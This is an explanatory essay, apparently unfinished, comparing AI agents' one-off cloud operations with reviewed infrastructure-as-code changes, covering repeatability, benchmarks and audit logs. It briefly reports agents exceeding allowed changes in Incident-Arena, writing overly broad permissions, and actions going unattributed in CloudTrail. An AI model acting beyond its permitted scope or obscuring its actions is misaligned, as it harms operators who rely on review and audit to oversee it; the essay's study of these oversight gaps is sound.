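# One-off operations by AI agents and infrastructure as code: how auditable is each?

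## What is the difference between asking an agent to change a system and changing its code?

Infrastructure as code (IaC) is the practice of describing servers, networks and databases in text files that a program uses to build and update them. Engineers keep these files under version control, as programmers do with ordinary software, so each revision is dated and signed. In many teams, a colleague reads each change before it takes effect. IaC matters most for production systems, the live systems that users depend on.

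An engineer can now also make the same change by asking an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands or calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The engineer asks in plain language for two more servers, and a few minutes later they are running. Nobody has written or reviewed code for the change, and no reusable code remains afterwards. Such a change is a one-off operation. The servers may be identical to the ones IaC would have produced, but the two methods differ in who knew about the change beforehand and in what a person finds when they come back to it six months later.

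### Four interfaces to one cloud

Many production systems run on machines rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways for customers to control those machines. They can use the buttons and forms in a web console, type commands at a command line, or write a program in a language such as Python or Java using libraries called software development kits. They can also use an infrastructure-as-code (IaC) tool, and the market leader is HashiCorp's Terraform.

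All four end in calls to the same cloud API, the provider's lowest-level interface, which accepts requests to read, create, update or delete a resource such as a server or a disk. Yang and colleagues compare it to the system calls of an operating system, because everything a customer can do in the cloud is done through some API call. The provider therefore receives much the same requests from a mouse click as from a Terraform run. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that, as a result, the providers' audit logs record changes to the infrastructure whichever interface they came through, so an agent's one-off operation leaves a trace.

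The interfaces differ in who works out the steps. The console, the command line and the libraries are imperative, meaning that the user states the steps, while IaC is declarative, meaning that the user states the result and leaves the steps to the tool. Yang and colleagues had early agents operate Azure through each of the four interfaces. One task was to turn a standard virtual machine (a rented share of a physical server) into a "spot" machine, a cheaper kind that the provider can take back. This meant saving an image of the old machine, destroying that machine and building a new one. The agent that wrote Terraform code only had to change one attribute, and Terraform carried out the steps. The other three agents had to go through the steps themselves, and they failed at saving the image. For just creating machines, however, the command-line agent needed the fewest steps, 1.6 on average.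 These agents ran on GPT-4-era models, so their success rates are out of date, but the division of labour between agent and tool still holds.

### How a change to the code goes through

Terraform's configuration files describe the system the team wants. The system that actually exists is spread over many cloud resources, which a program has to query one by one. The state file records which of these resources Terraform manages and their last known settings. Its main purpose, according to HashiCorp's *State*, is to link each entry in the configuration files to one particular object in the cloud. Without that link, Terraform could not identify which of several similar machines to change.

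HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* describes a team workflow in which an engineer edits the files on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the shared version. The pull request is accompanied by a plan. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform makes a plan by reading the current condition of the existing resources, comparing the files with its state, and listing the actions that would bring the cloud into line with the files. The plan itself changes nothing. Colleagues review the edit and the plan together to check whether the planned actions match what the engineer intended. They may also delay the change until a maintenance window.

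After the merge, the team reviews a fresh plan, because someone may have changed the system in the meantime. Terraform then applies the plan by carrying out its actions through the cloud API and updating the state file. Larger teams often run these stages in a pipeline, an automated sequence of jobs on a shared machine, so engineers don't have to keep the necessary passwords on their laptops.

### From three servers to five

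Suppose a team runs three web servers and wants five. In Terraform an argument called `count` sets the number of copies, as HashiCorp's *Manage similar resources with count* shows, so the edit is one line:

```
 resource "aws_instance" "web" {
-  count = 3
+  count = 5
```

The plan lists the two new servers with their settings and ends with the total `Plan: 2 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.` A reviewer can check that in seconds. If the author had typed 2 instead of 5, the total would show one server to destroy, and somebody would probably ask why. Once a colleague approves, the pull request holds the edit, the plan, the author's reason, any questions and the approver's name.

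Or someone on the team tells an agent that the site needs five web servers instead of three. The agent would probably look at the existing servers, copy their settings, start two more, connect them and check the result. On AWS the commands might look like this, with shortened identifiers:

```
aws ec2 describe-instances --filters "Name=tag:Role,Values=web"
aws ec2 run-instances --count 2 --image-id ami-07 --instance-type t3.small --subnet-id subnet-01
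aws elbv2 register-targets --target-group-arn web --targets Id=i-0a Id=i-0b
aws ec2 describe-instances --filters "Name=tag:Role,Values=web"
```

The person supplied the goal, and the agent chose everything else. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar split across about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt on average.

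The third command connects the new servers to the load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the files derive the load balancer's members from the list of servers, so new servers join automatically. An agent that changes the system directly has to find out that a load balancer exists. If it doesn't, the two new servers add to the bill but receive no visitors.

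Assuming that all goes well, this is what exists afterwards:

| | Edit to the code | Request to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running servers | Five | Five |
| Configuration file | `count = 5` | `count = 3` |
| State file | Five servers | Three servers |
| Revision history | The changed line, its author and the date | Nothing |
| Review record | Pull request with plan, comments and approver | None, unless the user approved the commands |
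| Provider's log | API calls under the pipeline's identity | API calls under the identity the agent used |
| Agent's transcript | None | Request, commands and results, if someone kept them |

In the right-hand column, the files no longer match the running system, a gap that engineers call configuration drift. Terraform will not flag the drift here because it checks only the resources it manages. Yang and colleagues note that it does not detect anything engineers create outside it, and the two new servers fall into that category. If another engineer later changes the 3 to a 5, believing the job still needs doing, the system will end up with seven servers.

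In the left-hand column, the pull request and the approver come from the team's rules, not from the use of code. In HashiCorp's account of a person working alone, that person edits the file, reads the plan and types "yes", and nobody else reviews the change. An agent's user may also see more than the table suggests, because Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%.

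### Three arrangements, not two

An agent can also edit the infrastructure code, and the change then goes through the same review and pipeline as a human's. TechTarget's *IT orgs cautiously try AI agents for infrastructure as code*, which collects experiences from the spring of 2026, suggests that regulated companies mostly work this way. The consulting firm EY lets an IBM agent change code for its tax platform, including Terraform, but humans review every pull request before anything reaches production. At TD Bank, Microsoft's Copilot did about 15% of the work on a network automation project, mostly repetitive jobs such as writing tests. An engineer at a medical device company was glad that his agent caught bugs, but found that it kept inventing nonexistent settings that would have passed the standard validation.

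An agent can also run the IaC tool itself. HashiCorp provides a server for this that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP Server*, some of the server's functions stay off until an administrator enables operations. Until then, an agent can queue a run, but the run waits for a person. Once operations are enabled, the agent can start runs that need no approval. The code, the plan and the state file all still exist, but perhaps no human reads the plan.

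In the last case, a true one-off operation, the agent calls the cloud API with no IaC in between. AWS (2026) made its product for this, the AWS MCP Server, generally available on May 6. According to the accompanying blog post, a single tool in the server can execute any of more than 15,000 API operations with the user's existing credentials. Administrators can limit the agent to reading while the same user keeps the right to make changes, and the provider's log records the calls. AWS also reports that agents without such help tend to build infrastructure through the command line instead of AWS's IaC tools, and that they write access permissions that are far too broad. A team may therefore get direct operation unless someone steers the agent towards code.

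The line between asking an agent to change a system and changing its code is not sharp. Spacelift, a vendor of IaC management software, offers a product called Intent, in which an agent creates resources from a natural language request without Terraform code. Intent checks operations against written policies before they run, and keeps a state record and a history of operations. Vega, a British fintech firm that TechTarget interviewed, is trying it, but only in non-production environments.

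### Reproducibility, audit trail and blast radius

These arrangements can be compared by three standards. One is reproducibility, the ability to repeat an operation from whatever material survives and get the same result, on the same system or a new one. Applying the file with `count = 5` a second time does nothing, because five servers already exist. Engineers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that it gives the same end result whether it runs once or many times. The agent's launch command is not idempotent, because running it a second time starts two more servers.

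An audit trail is the set of records that lets an outsider establish what changed, when and why, who or what made the change, and who authorized it. For the five servers, the provider's log shows what changed and when under either method. The reason is harder to establish, because an explanation such as "extra capacity for the holiday sale" might be in the pull request, in the agent's transcript, or not recorded at all.

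Blast radius is how much of a system one mistaken or malicious action can damage. It depends at least as much on what the tool is permitted to do as on the size of the task. An agent asked to start two servers may have credentials that also let it delete a database, and a pipeline's credentials may be just as broad.

### How common direct operation is in 2026

No available figure isolates one-off operations in production. The closest is Anthropic's session data, in which 17% of Claude Code sessions were mainly about operating software (deploying it, configuring it, running pipelines, monitoring systems). The share rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The data does not separate production from test systems, or changing a system from monitoring one. It also leaves out sessions without a person at the keyboard, which probably include a good deal of automated operation.

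Anthropic's earlier study sampled 998,481 tool calls, meaning single actions by agents, from customers who build on its models. One cluster consisted of deploying fixes to production web applications. Anthropic estimates that 73% of all the sampled calls had a human involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. A model made these judgements from individual calls and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one.

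Surveys come closer to the question, but their results vary widely. The technology site VentureBeat polled 140 readers and panel members in August 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 27% already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation, 20% were building towards it and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share allowing or preparing for such changes was 75% in July and 56% in August. The respondents selected themselves and the July and August groups were separate, so the size of the drop deserves little weight.

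Adoption figures from companies with something to sell range from one in five to nearly three in four. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Riverbed survey in which one organisation in five had automated IT operations, and 77% of respondents said their organisation did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that Caylent, a cloud consultancy, put the share running agents autonomously in production at 59.5%. The highest figure, 72%, comes from Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026), but it measures "use" of agents in IT operations and software delivery, which would include agents that only read logs.

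VentureBeat's 27% is the most usable of these numbers because the question was about production changes that no human checks. But it includes code that an agent sends through a pipeline, so the share of organisations that officially let an agent call the cloud API in production with nobody checking first is probably smaller. Unofficial use would raise that share, but the survey may have missed some of it, because more than half of the respondents make the final decision on buying AI and may not know what an engineer does with an agent and a set of credentials.

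## Can an agent's operation be repeated with the same result?

Repeating an operation can mean taking the same steps again, or reaching the same end state by whatever steps are now needed. Suppose someone mistakenly deletes the two new servers from the five-server example and the team wants them back. If an agent created those servers, the team has the wording of the request and perhaps a transcript of the commands.

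Running the commands from the transcript again can produce a different result. The launch command starts two servers with new identifiers, but the next command still uses the old ones from the transcript. It tries to connect `i-0a` and `i-0b`, which no longer exist, to the load balancer. The new servers are never connected, so they receive no traffic.

If the agent is sent the same request again, it works toward the end state instead. "Five web servers instead of three" specifies a total, so a careful agent that counts three starts two more. If all five are still running, it should do nothing. But the launch command in the example did not give the new servers the `Role` label that the agent used to find the old ones, so a second agent that counts by label would find three servers and start two more. If the request had been "add two servers", even an agent that made no mistakes would add two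 every time.

If the files set `count = 5`, the result is five managed servers whether Terraform has to create two, five or none, so nobody has to think about the steps.

### Why the same request leads to different commands

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

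In practice the output still varies, because computers round off when they add decimals and the order of the additions affects the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed most of the variation to server load. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with the traffic, which can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers. In September 2025 the lab rejected the common explanation that a chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical pass through a model usually contains no addition that depends on which core finishes first (quoted in Willison, 2025). If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can decide between them, and all the text that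 follows, including an agent's commands, may then differ.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Every run matched when the model used calculation routines unaffected by batch size, which added about 34% overhead. When a customer rents a model, only the provider can remove this source of variation. Some services let the customer set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee identical results from a remote service.

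Even a deterministic model would not make an agent repeatable, because an agent also responds to what it reads. *Chronicle* (2026), which presents a method for turning agents' failures into tests, points out that tools return information about a world that has changed since the last run, and that retries and routing alter how often a step runs. If the list of servers is longer on Tuesday than on Monday, the agent chooses its next command based on different text. The user's wording is also part of that text. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that most models handled injected tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

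The model can also change. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on infrastructure tasks and excluded services that pick a model for each request, because the vendor can change the selection without notice. It recorded the exact version of every model and of the software around it. A team investigating an agent's operation months later needs the same information, though the old model may have been withdrawn by then.

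### How much agents vary from run to run

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much of the variation comes from the model alone. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same input. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tools called into the other. The average similarity was 0.87, where 1 means identical lists. The arguments (the values passed to each tool) overlapped less, with an average of 0.69. This overlap fell to 0.52 for vague requests, and the clarity of the request affected it more than the model did. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps.

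Differences in the arguments did not predict failure, so Yagubyan calls them benign. This probably does not apply to infrastructure. Searching for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same person, but the arguments of a launch command include the machine type and the network, and changing either produces a different server. The study also used models from the period of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, run at temperature 1.0.

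Rabanser and colleagues used more recent models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero, except for reasoning models, which do not offer that setting. An agent's outcome consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can solve a problem in more ways. Using a better model therefore won't necessarily make an operation more repeatable. But the tasks were web research and simulated customer service, and administering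 servers may leave less room for variation.

### One success in three tries, or three in a row

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, the 2024 customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues also used. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

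- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k
- pass^k = *p*^k

For *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 3, an agent has a 0.992 probability of succeeding at least once (pass@k) but only a 0.512 probability of succeeding all three times (pass^k).

Pass@k makes sense when someone can check the attempts and throw away the bad ones, as with undeployed code. On a production system, a failed attempt may already have changed something, so the next attempt starts from a different state and the damage may remain. Pass^k is the more useful measure for a team that wants an agent to rotate passwords every month.

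The formulas apply to a single task. An average over many tasks can hide how failures are distributed among them, which is the central problem in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026). If an agent always succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, its average success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 0.8. Real agents fall somewhere between that extreme and the other, in which every attempt at every task has the same independent chance of success. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. Running each task once would not have distinguished those 12 from the 12 it passed only sometimes.

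Pass^k measures whether repeated attempts pass a test, so an agent can get a perfect score even if its results differ. For example, two servers can both answer visitors but have different software versions or access rules.

### Idempotence, convergence and the argument about order

System administrators had this problem long before language models, because their hand-typed commands and scripts did something different on each machine. Part of their solution was to make operations idempotent, so that applying one twice has the same result as applying it once (*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)). "Make sure the file contains this line" is idempotent, but "add this line to the file" is not, because repeating it adds the line again.

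Convergence is a stronger property than idempotence. Repeated runs of a convergent operation bring a machine closer to one described state, whatever state it started in. An idempotent operation may not do this. For example, "Install a web server if there isn't one" is idempotent, but it leaves the old version on a machine that already has one and installs a new version on a machine that has none.

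Traugott and Brown (2002) argue in *Why Order Matters* that even convergence is not enough. In 1994, Traugott built a tool to control 300 machines at a bank, and his group used it to rebuild trading floors at short notice. The tool applied changes to every machine in a fixed order, mostly by accident, and he noticed how useful this was only when he tried tools that did not.

Traugott and Brown sort ways of managing machines into three groups. In a divergent system, the machines drift from any common baseline. A convergent tool checks selected files against a description and corrects them, but every machine still contains files that the tool does not manage. In a congruent system, the whole disk apart from user data matches a complete description. To test for congruence, they ask how a team would rebuild its oldest and most complex machine if it were destroyed. If the team can replay years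 of work in an hour, unattended, and needs backups only for the users' data, the system is probably congruent.

Traugott and Brown argue that the order of changes matters because an administration tool runs on the machine it is changing. Installing a new version of a shared library, for example, can alter the tool's own behavior and the result of every later change. They compare such a machine to a Turing machine, the theoretical model of a computer, to show that nobody can reliably predict these effects by inspecting the changes, so the team has to test them. But a test on one machine is informative about another only if both have been through the same changes in the same order. They conclude that applying the same changes in the same order is the cheapest way to keep two machines identical.

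Mark Burgess, who created the convergent tool CFEngine, takes the opposite view. His conference slides, *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, call ordered sequential control a myth and describe it as fragile because the outcome depends on the starting point instead of the end point. If step 7 of 20 fails, or someone alters the machine halfway through, the remaining steps no longer produce the intended result. A convergent tool checks the machine again and corrects what it finds. Traugott and Brown concede that convergent tools are better at such self-repair. Both sides argue largely from experience with their own tools, and the claim about cost in *Why Order Matters* is a prediction, not a measurement.

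Their paper has still had a practical influence. In *Thoughts on systems management methods*, Kauhaus calls it a career-changing moment and revisits it 15 years later to explain why his hosting company moved to NixOS, a version of Linux that builds the whole system from a description. Many cloud teams also avoid the ordering problem by replacing a machine with a fresh copy of a stored image instead of modifying it, so no machine accumulates many changes.

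One-off operations by agents fall under divergence, since Traugott and Brown name ad hoc manual changes among its main causes. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the order of an agent's actions varies between runs. An agent that patches twenty servers one after another could therefore carry out the steps in a slightly different order on each. All twenty might pass their checks that day, and the differences would show up only when the next upgrade fails on three of them.

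### Where infrastructure as code fails to repeat

Terraform is a convergent tool by this classification. It manages only the resources in its files, so two systems built from the same files can still differ in whatever the files omit.

Runs of the same configuration file can also produce different results if the file doesn't specify versions. Szorc (2013), in *The Importance of Time on Automated Machine Configuration*, complained that configuration tools are good at producing today's configuration when administrators often need yesterday's. A file that asks for a web server program without a version number installs the newest version, so machines built in March and October can run different software even though nobody has changed the file. A Terraform file that asks for the latest machine image has the same problem. The remedy is pinning, or writing exact versions in the file, but someone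 then has to update them or the system misses security fixes.

Terraform's results also depend on the state file, which teams usually keep apart from the code. Applying `count = 5` is idempotent only while Terraform has this file. Without it, Terraform has no record of the five running servers and plans to create five more. The code doesn't include the contents of a database either, so a rebuilt database server is empty unless the team has a backup to restore.

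Defects in the tools are another limit. A plug-in that sends the wrong value for a setting will send it on every run, so the result will be repeatable but wrong. For reasons like this, Traugott and Brown insist that no tool removes the need for testing. Still, an engineer can usually correct an unpinned version or a faulty plug-in once, and the fix carries over to later runs. Rewording a request to an agent gives no comparable assurance about the next run.

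### An early comparison of interfaces

The four-interface experiment by Yang and colleagues dates from June 2025 and is mainly of historical interest. The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, set three tasks in creating virtual machines, three in updating them and five in monitoring them. They made eight trials of each task with differently worded prompts. The success rates were:

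| Interface | Creating | Updating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software library (Python) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Command line | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| IaC (Terraform) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Web console | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The Terraform agent did well at creating machines and badly at the rest. The exception was the "spot" machine task, where the Terraform agent did best. For updates it needed Terraform's record of the existing system, which was too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Yang and colleagues expected longer context windows to help. On monitoring tasks the agent invented code that was not Terraform or used outdated methods, and Terraform is also poorly suited to reading live measurements.

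These figures are weak evidence about repeatability. Every rate is a multiple of one third where there were three tasks, and of one fifth where there were five. Either the agents got the same result on a given task in all eight trials, or the researchers gave each task one overall score instead of scoring each trial. The prompts also differed between trials, so the experiment could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

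### Operations agents in 2026

InfraBench (Gao et al., August 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 tasks, such as recovering a crashed database and setting up a storage cluster. Each combination attempted every task three times, each time on a freshly built system. The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. It solved 10 of the 12 tasks at least once.

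Across all agents, 91.5% of the tests' checks on whether the system worked when the agent finished passed, but only 80.9% of those on durability, such as whether a repair survived a restart. An agent can fail a durability check by fixing the running system without changing the configuration the system reads when it starts, which leaves the machine unable to reproduce its own repaired state. Only 38.9% of the clean-up checks passed, though all of these checks came from two tasks. One of those tasks recreated an incident at a university computing centre, where the agent had to repair a broken trust relationship between servers and mark the incident as closed. Only one attempt, with Grok 4.5, did both, so none of the 18 combinations succeeded in all three of its attempts.

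Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, planted faults in three applications running on Kubernetes, a system that runs and restarts programs across a group of machines. Ten models made 3,000 attempts at 20 repairs, with an hour for each. A program then tested the service under continuing traffic, checked that the repair would last and looked for changes the task did not allow. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 0.59 for a single attempt. Its pass^3, the probability that three attempts at the same repair all succeed, was 0.41, and its pass^5 was 0.33.

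If all the repairs had been equally hard for the model, a rate of 0.59 would have given a pass^3 of about 0.21 and a pass^5 of about 0.07. The real figures are higher because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. It passed all 15 attempts at three tasks and none at four others. The 15 attempts cover five settings for how long the model reasons, so not all of the variation on the remaining tasks is chance. This is fairly good news for a team, because it can use repeated trials to find out which recurring jobs an agent handles dependably, which it couldn't learn from an average success rate.

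The action records in Incident-Arena also show how correct steps can lead to different end states. In 1,638 attempts, the agents carried out every action in the reference solution, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too soon, for example while a queue was still clearing or damaged records remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by continuing to adjust a system it had already fixed. Attempts passed 70% of the time when the agent made no further changes after the full repair, and 53% of the time when it did. More reasoning hardly helped. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, going from the lowest to the highest raised the success rate from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

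In the reported experiment, Fu and colleagues ran the reference solution as a script only once on each of the 20 tasks, and it passed them all. The people who wrote the scripts knew what was broken because they had planted the faults. The result therefore supports using a script when somebody already knows the solution, but it does not show that scripts are better than agents at incident response.

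In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), where faults overlap and keep arriving, the best score was 41.3 out of 100. The agents often located the faults but seldom repaired them in time as the load grew. An agent on a real production system would face conditions closer to these than to a fresh copy with a single incident.

### Writing the script once

A middle course is to have an agent work out how to do a job and save its method as a script. Once a person has reviewed the script, it is used for the job from then on. Yang and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025, in which the agent would experiment in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then write a program that engineers could check before it ran on the real system.

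Some engineers have reached the same idea out of frustration. *When to write a script instead of letting the agent reason*, a note from the software testing company mabl, describes Claude inventing the same sequence of commands in three different ways across sessions, "usually right, sometimes wrong, always slow". The note calls for a shared directory of scripts for jobs with a known shape. In *Script Your Code Migrations*, Keleher adds that the logic of a short script is easier to review than thousands of lines that an agent has changed one by one. His example added names to 2,113 database queries in source code, but the same reasoning applies to changing a setting on several hundred servers.

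A saved transcript is not yet a usable script, as the deleted servers showed. For the five-server job, the script has to count before it acts:

```
running=$(aws ec2 describe-instances \
  --filters "Name=tag:Role,Values=web" \
            "Name=instance-state-name,Values=pending,running" \
  --query "length(Reservations[].Instances[])" --output text)
missing=$((5 - running))
if [ "$missing" -gt 0 ]; then
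  aws ec2 run-instances --count "$missing" --image-id ami-07 \
    --instance-type t3.small --subnet-id subnet-01 \
    --tag-specifications "ResourceType=instance,Tags=[{Key=Role,Value=web}]"
fi
```

The script labels the new servers so that the next run counts them. A second run therefore finds five servers and does nothing. The connection to the load balancer would need a similar check. With these additions, the script reimplements a small part of Terraform, which is a reason to use Terraform for resources that a team intends to keep and scripts for jobs such as restarts and data repairs.

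Several research projects try to automate the conversion. *Good to Go* (2026) records one successful run, identifies the values that will change next time and replays the rest without a model. *Compiled AI* (2026) has the model write code once and requires the code to pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before deployment. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) investigates which steps of a task can become fixed code. In one family of tasks, every step could, but the other families still needed a few limited decisions on each run. According to the paper, the main drawback of a fixed script is that it is likely to break on the first request that is worded differently and names a different alarm, which an agent would handle.

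*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct comparison. Agents handled 488 cases covered by 11 written procedures, either following the text directly or working through a compiled version, in which each step declares what it reads and writes and explicit rules determine the next step. The compiled version resolved 28 percentage points more cases and was 56 points more consistent over repeated runs. But a compiled step can itself call an agent, so the experiment compares loosely organised agent work with tightly organised agent work, not an agent with an ordinary script. The procedures also come from professional fields (the paper's running example assigns patients to care programmes), and servers may behave differently. Performance fell by 16 points when the stage that checks the compiled version against the original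 text was removed. A model can also make mistakes when writing a procedure down, and a mistake in a script recurs on every run.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a production system at Microsoft Azure that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. A new kind of incident goes to an agent, which may read freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. After at least ten successful runs, with 90% or more following the same sequence of actions, the method can become a fixed series of steps in which a model only interprets information. After 50 more successes and a human review, it can become a script that uses no model. In eight months the share of incidents handled by scripts rose from zero to about 45%, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled. Malik is reporting on his own employer's system and had no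 comparison group, so these changes may have other causes too.

One of the scripts in this system broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system returned the job to the version that uses a model, which could read the new format, and brought the script back after a series of clean runs. A team without such a fallback would have to notice the failure and repair the script. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) notes that even when nothing breaks this way, generated scripts need the right language runtime and libraries wherever they run.

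The thresholds also exclude rare operations. An operation that a team runs once a year would take at least ten years to reach ten successful runs, let alone sixty. In Malik's system, a quarter of executions still went to agents after eight months. For these operations, a team cannot count on getting the same result again and has to rely on the record of what the agent did.

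## What record does each way of working leave?

Six months after a team went from three web servers to five, an auditor asks about the change. The auditor wants to know what someone was trying to achieve, why they chose these steps, who authorised them, which actions took place and what the result was. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a similar list for agents of every kind in *Auditable Agents*, and add whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also point out that a record can mention an action without including enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, a log might show that an agent queried a database but omit the query.

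For the five servers, the evidence might look like this:

| Question | Reviewed change to the code | One-off operation by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone want? | Ticket, description of the pull request | Prompt |
| Why these steps? | Review comments, if any | Transcript, with the agent's written reasoning |
| Who authorised them? | Approval of the pull request | A "yes" in the agent's interface, a standing permission, or nothing |
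| Which actions took place? | Plan, apply log, provider's log | Commands in the transcript, provider's log |
| What was the result? | State file, running system | Any checks the agent made, running system |

Both columns of the table have an entry in every row, but the ticket, the review and the approval for infrastructure as code are in shared systems, where the author of the change usually cannot edit them without being noticed. For a one-off agent operation, the prompt, the reasoning and the "yes" are often all in one file that the agent's own software wrote on one engineer's laptop.

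IaC also gives the auditor a way to test the result. If a new Terraform plan shows no changes, the managed resources still match the files. After a one-off operation, no file describes the intended result, so the auditor can only compare the running servers with the prompt.

### What the provider's log captures

AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, is turned on when a customer opens an account. Each entry covers one request and lists the operation, the time, the requester's identity and network address, and the parameters. For the agent's launch command, an auditor would find the operation `RunInstances`, a count of two, the machine image, the machine type and the subnet. A launch by Terraform would leave much the same entry. CloudTrail also logs requests that AWS refused, so an auditor can see an agent's failed attempts even if the agent doesn't report them.

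The log entries don't include the reason for the change. Software can sometimes infer a purpose from a pattern of calls, but the log can't show whether the person asked for two more servers, or asked for a faster website and the agent decided to add the servers.

CloudTrail has gaps, too. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* classes operations on or inside a resource, such as deleting a single file from storage, separately as data events. These can be very numerous, and CloudTrail logs them only if the customer selects them. If an agent logs in to a server and edits a file there, CloudTrail doesn't record the edit because it involves no call to the cloud API. Terraform users have the same gap whenever anyone works inside their servers by hand.

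By default, the log also covers only the last 90 days of management events, such as the launch of a server. To keep a longer record, the customer has to create a trail, which copies the entries into the customer's own storage.

### Whose name is in the log?

An agent running in an engineer's terminal normally uses the engineer's credentials, so CloudTrail records the agent's actions under the engineer's identity. The entries don't reliably show whether the engineer or the agent issued a command.

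AWS partly addresses this by adding two markers to requests that come through the MCP servers it hosts. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any such request, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` names the server. Access rules can refer to both, so administrators can give an agent fewer rights than its user. An AWS training exercise, *CloudTrail*, shows users how to find the second marker in the log and separate the agent's actions from their own.

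These markers identify the route a request took, not whether a person or an agent made it. The agent in the five-server example ran `aws ec2 run-instances` at the command line, so its request would carry no marker. Agents often work that way, so an auditor who filters for the marker will find some agent activity but cannot conclude that people made the other requests.

The AWS MCP Server also logs each request it receives. The sample entry in the documentation includes the request's exact parameters and a session identifier, which would let an auditor group the calls from one conversation. But the sample is classed as a data event, so a team on default settings may not be keeping these entries. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Google's MCP servers similarly write to the Data Access logs, and an administrator has to turn on logging for them.

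Giving an agent its own identity keeps it from being confused with a person. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes an identity that belongs to one agent and lasts as long as the agent does. Google considers this safer than a service account, the usual kind of account for programs. Google announced these identities in April 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*).

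However, giving an agent a separate identity can hide the person using it. In an example from *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026), a user asks an agent to list some storage, and CloudTrail records a name like `agentcore-bot` but does not identify the user. Ellin's employer, Teleport, sells a product for this problem, but the problem is real. An auditor needs to know both the agent and the user. Google's log format has fields for delegation between accounts, and AWS can link a call to the sign-in session in which a user authorised the agent's software, provided the agent signed in that way.

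### A "yes" in a chat window

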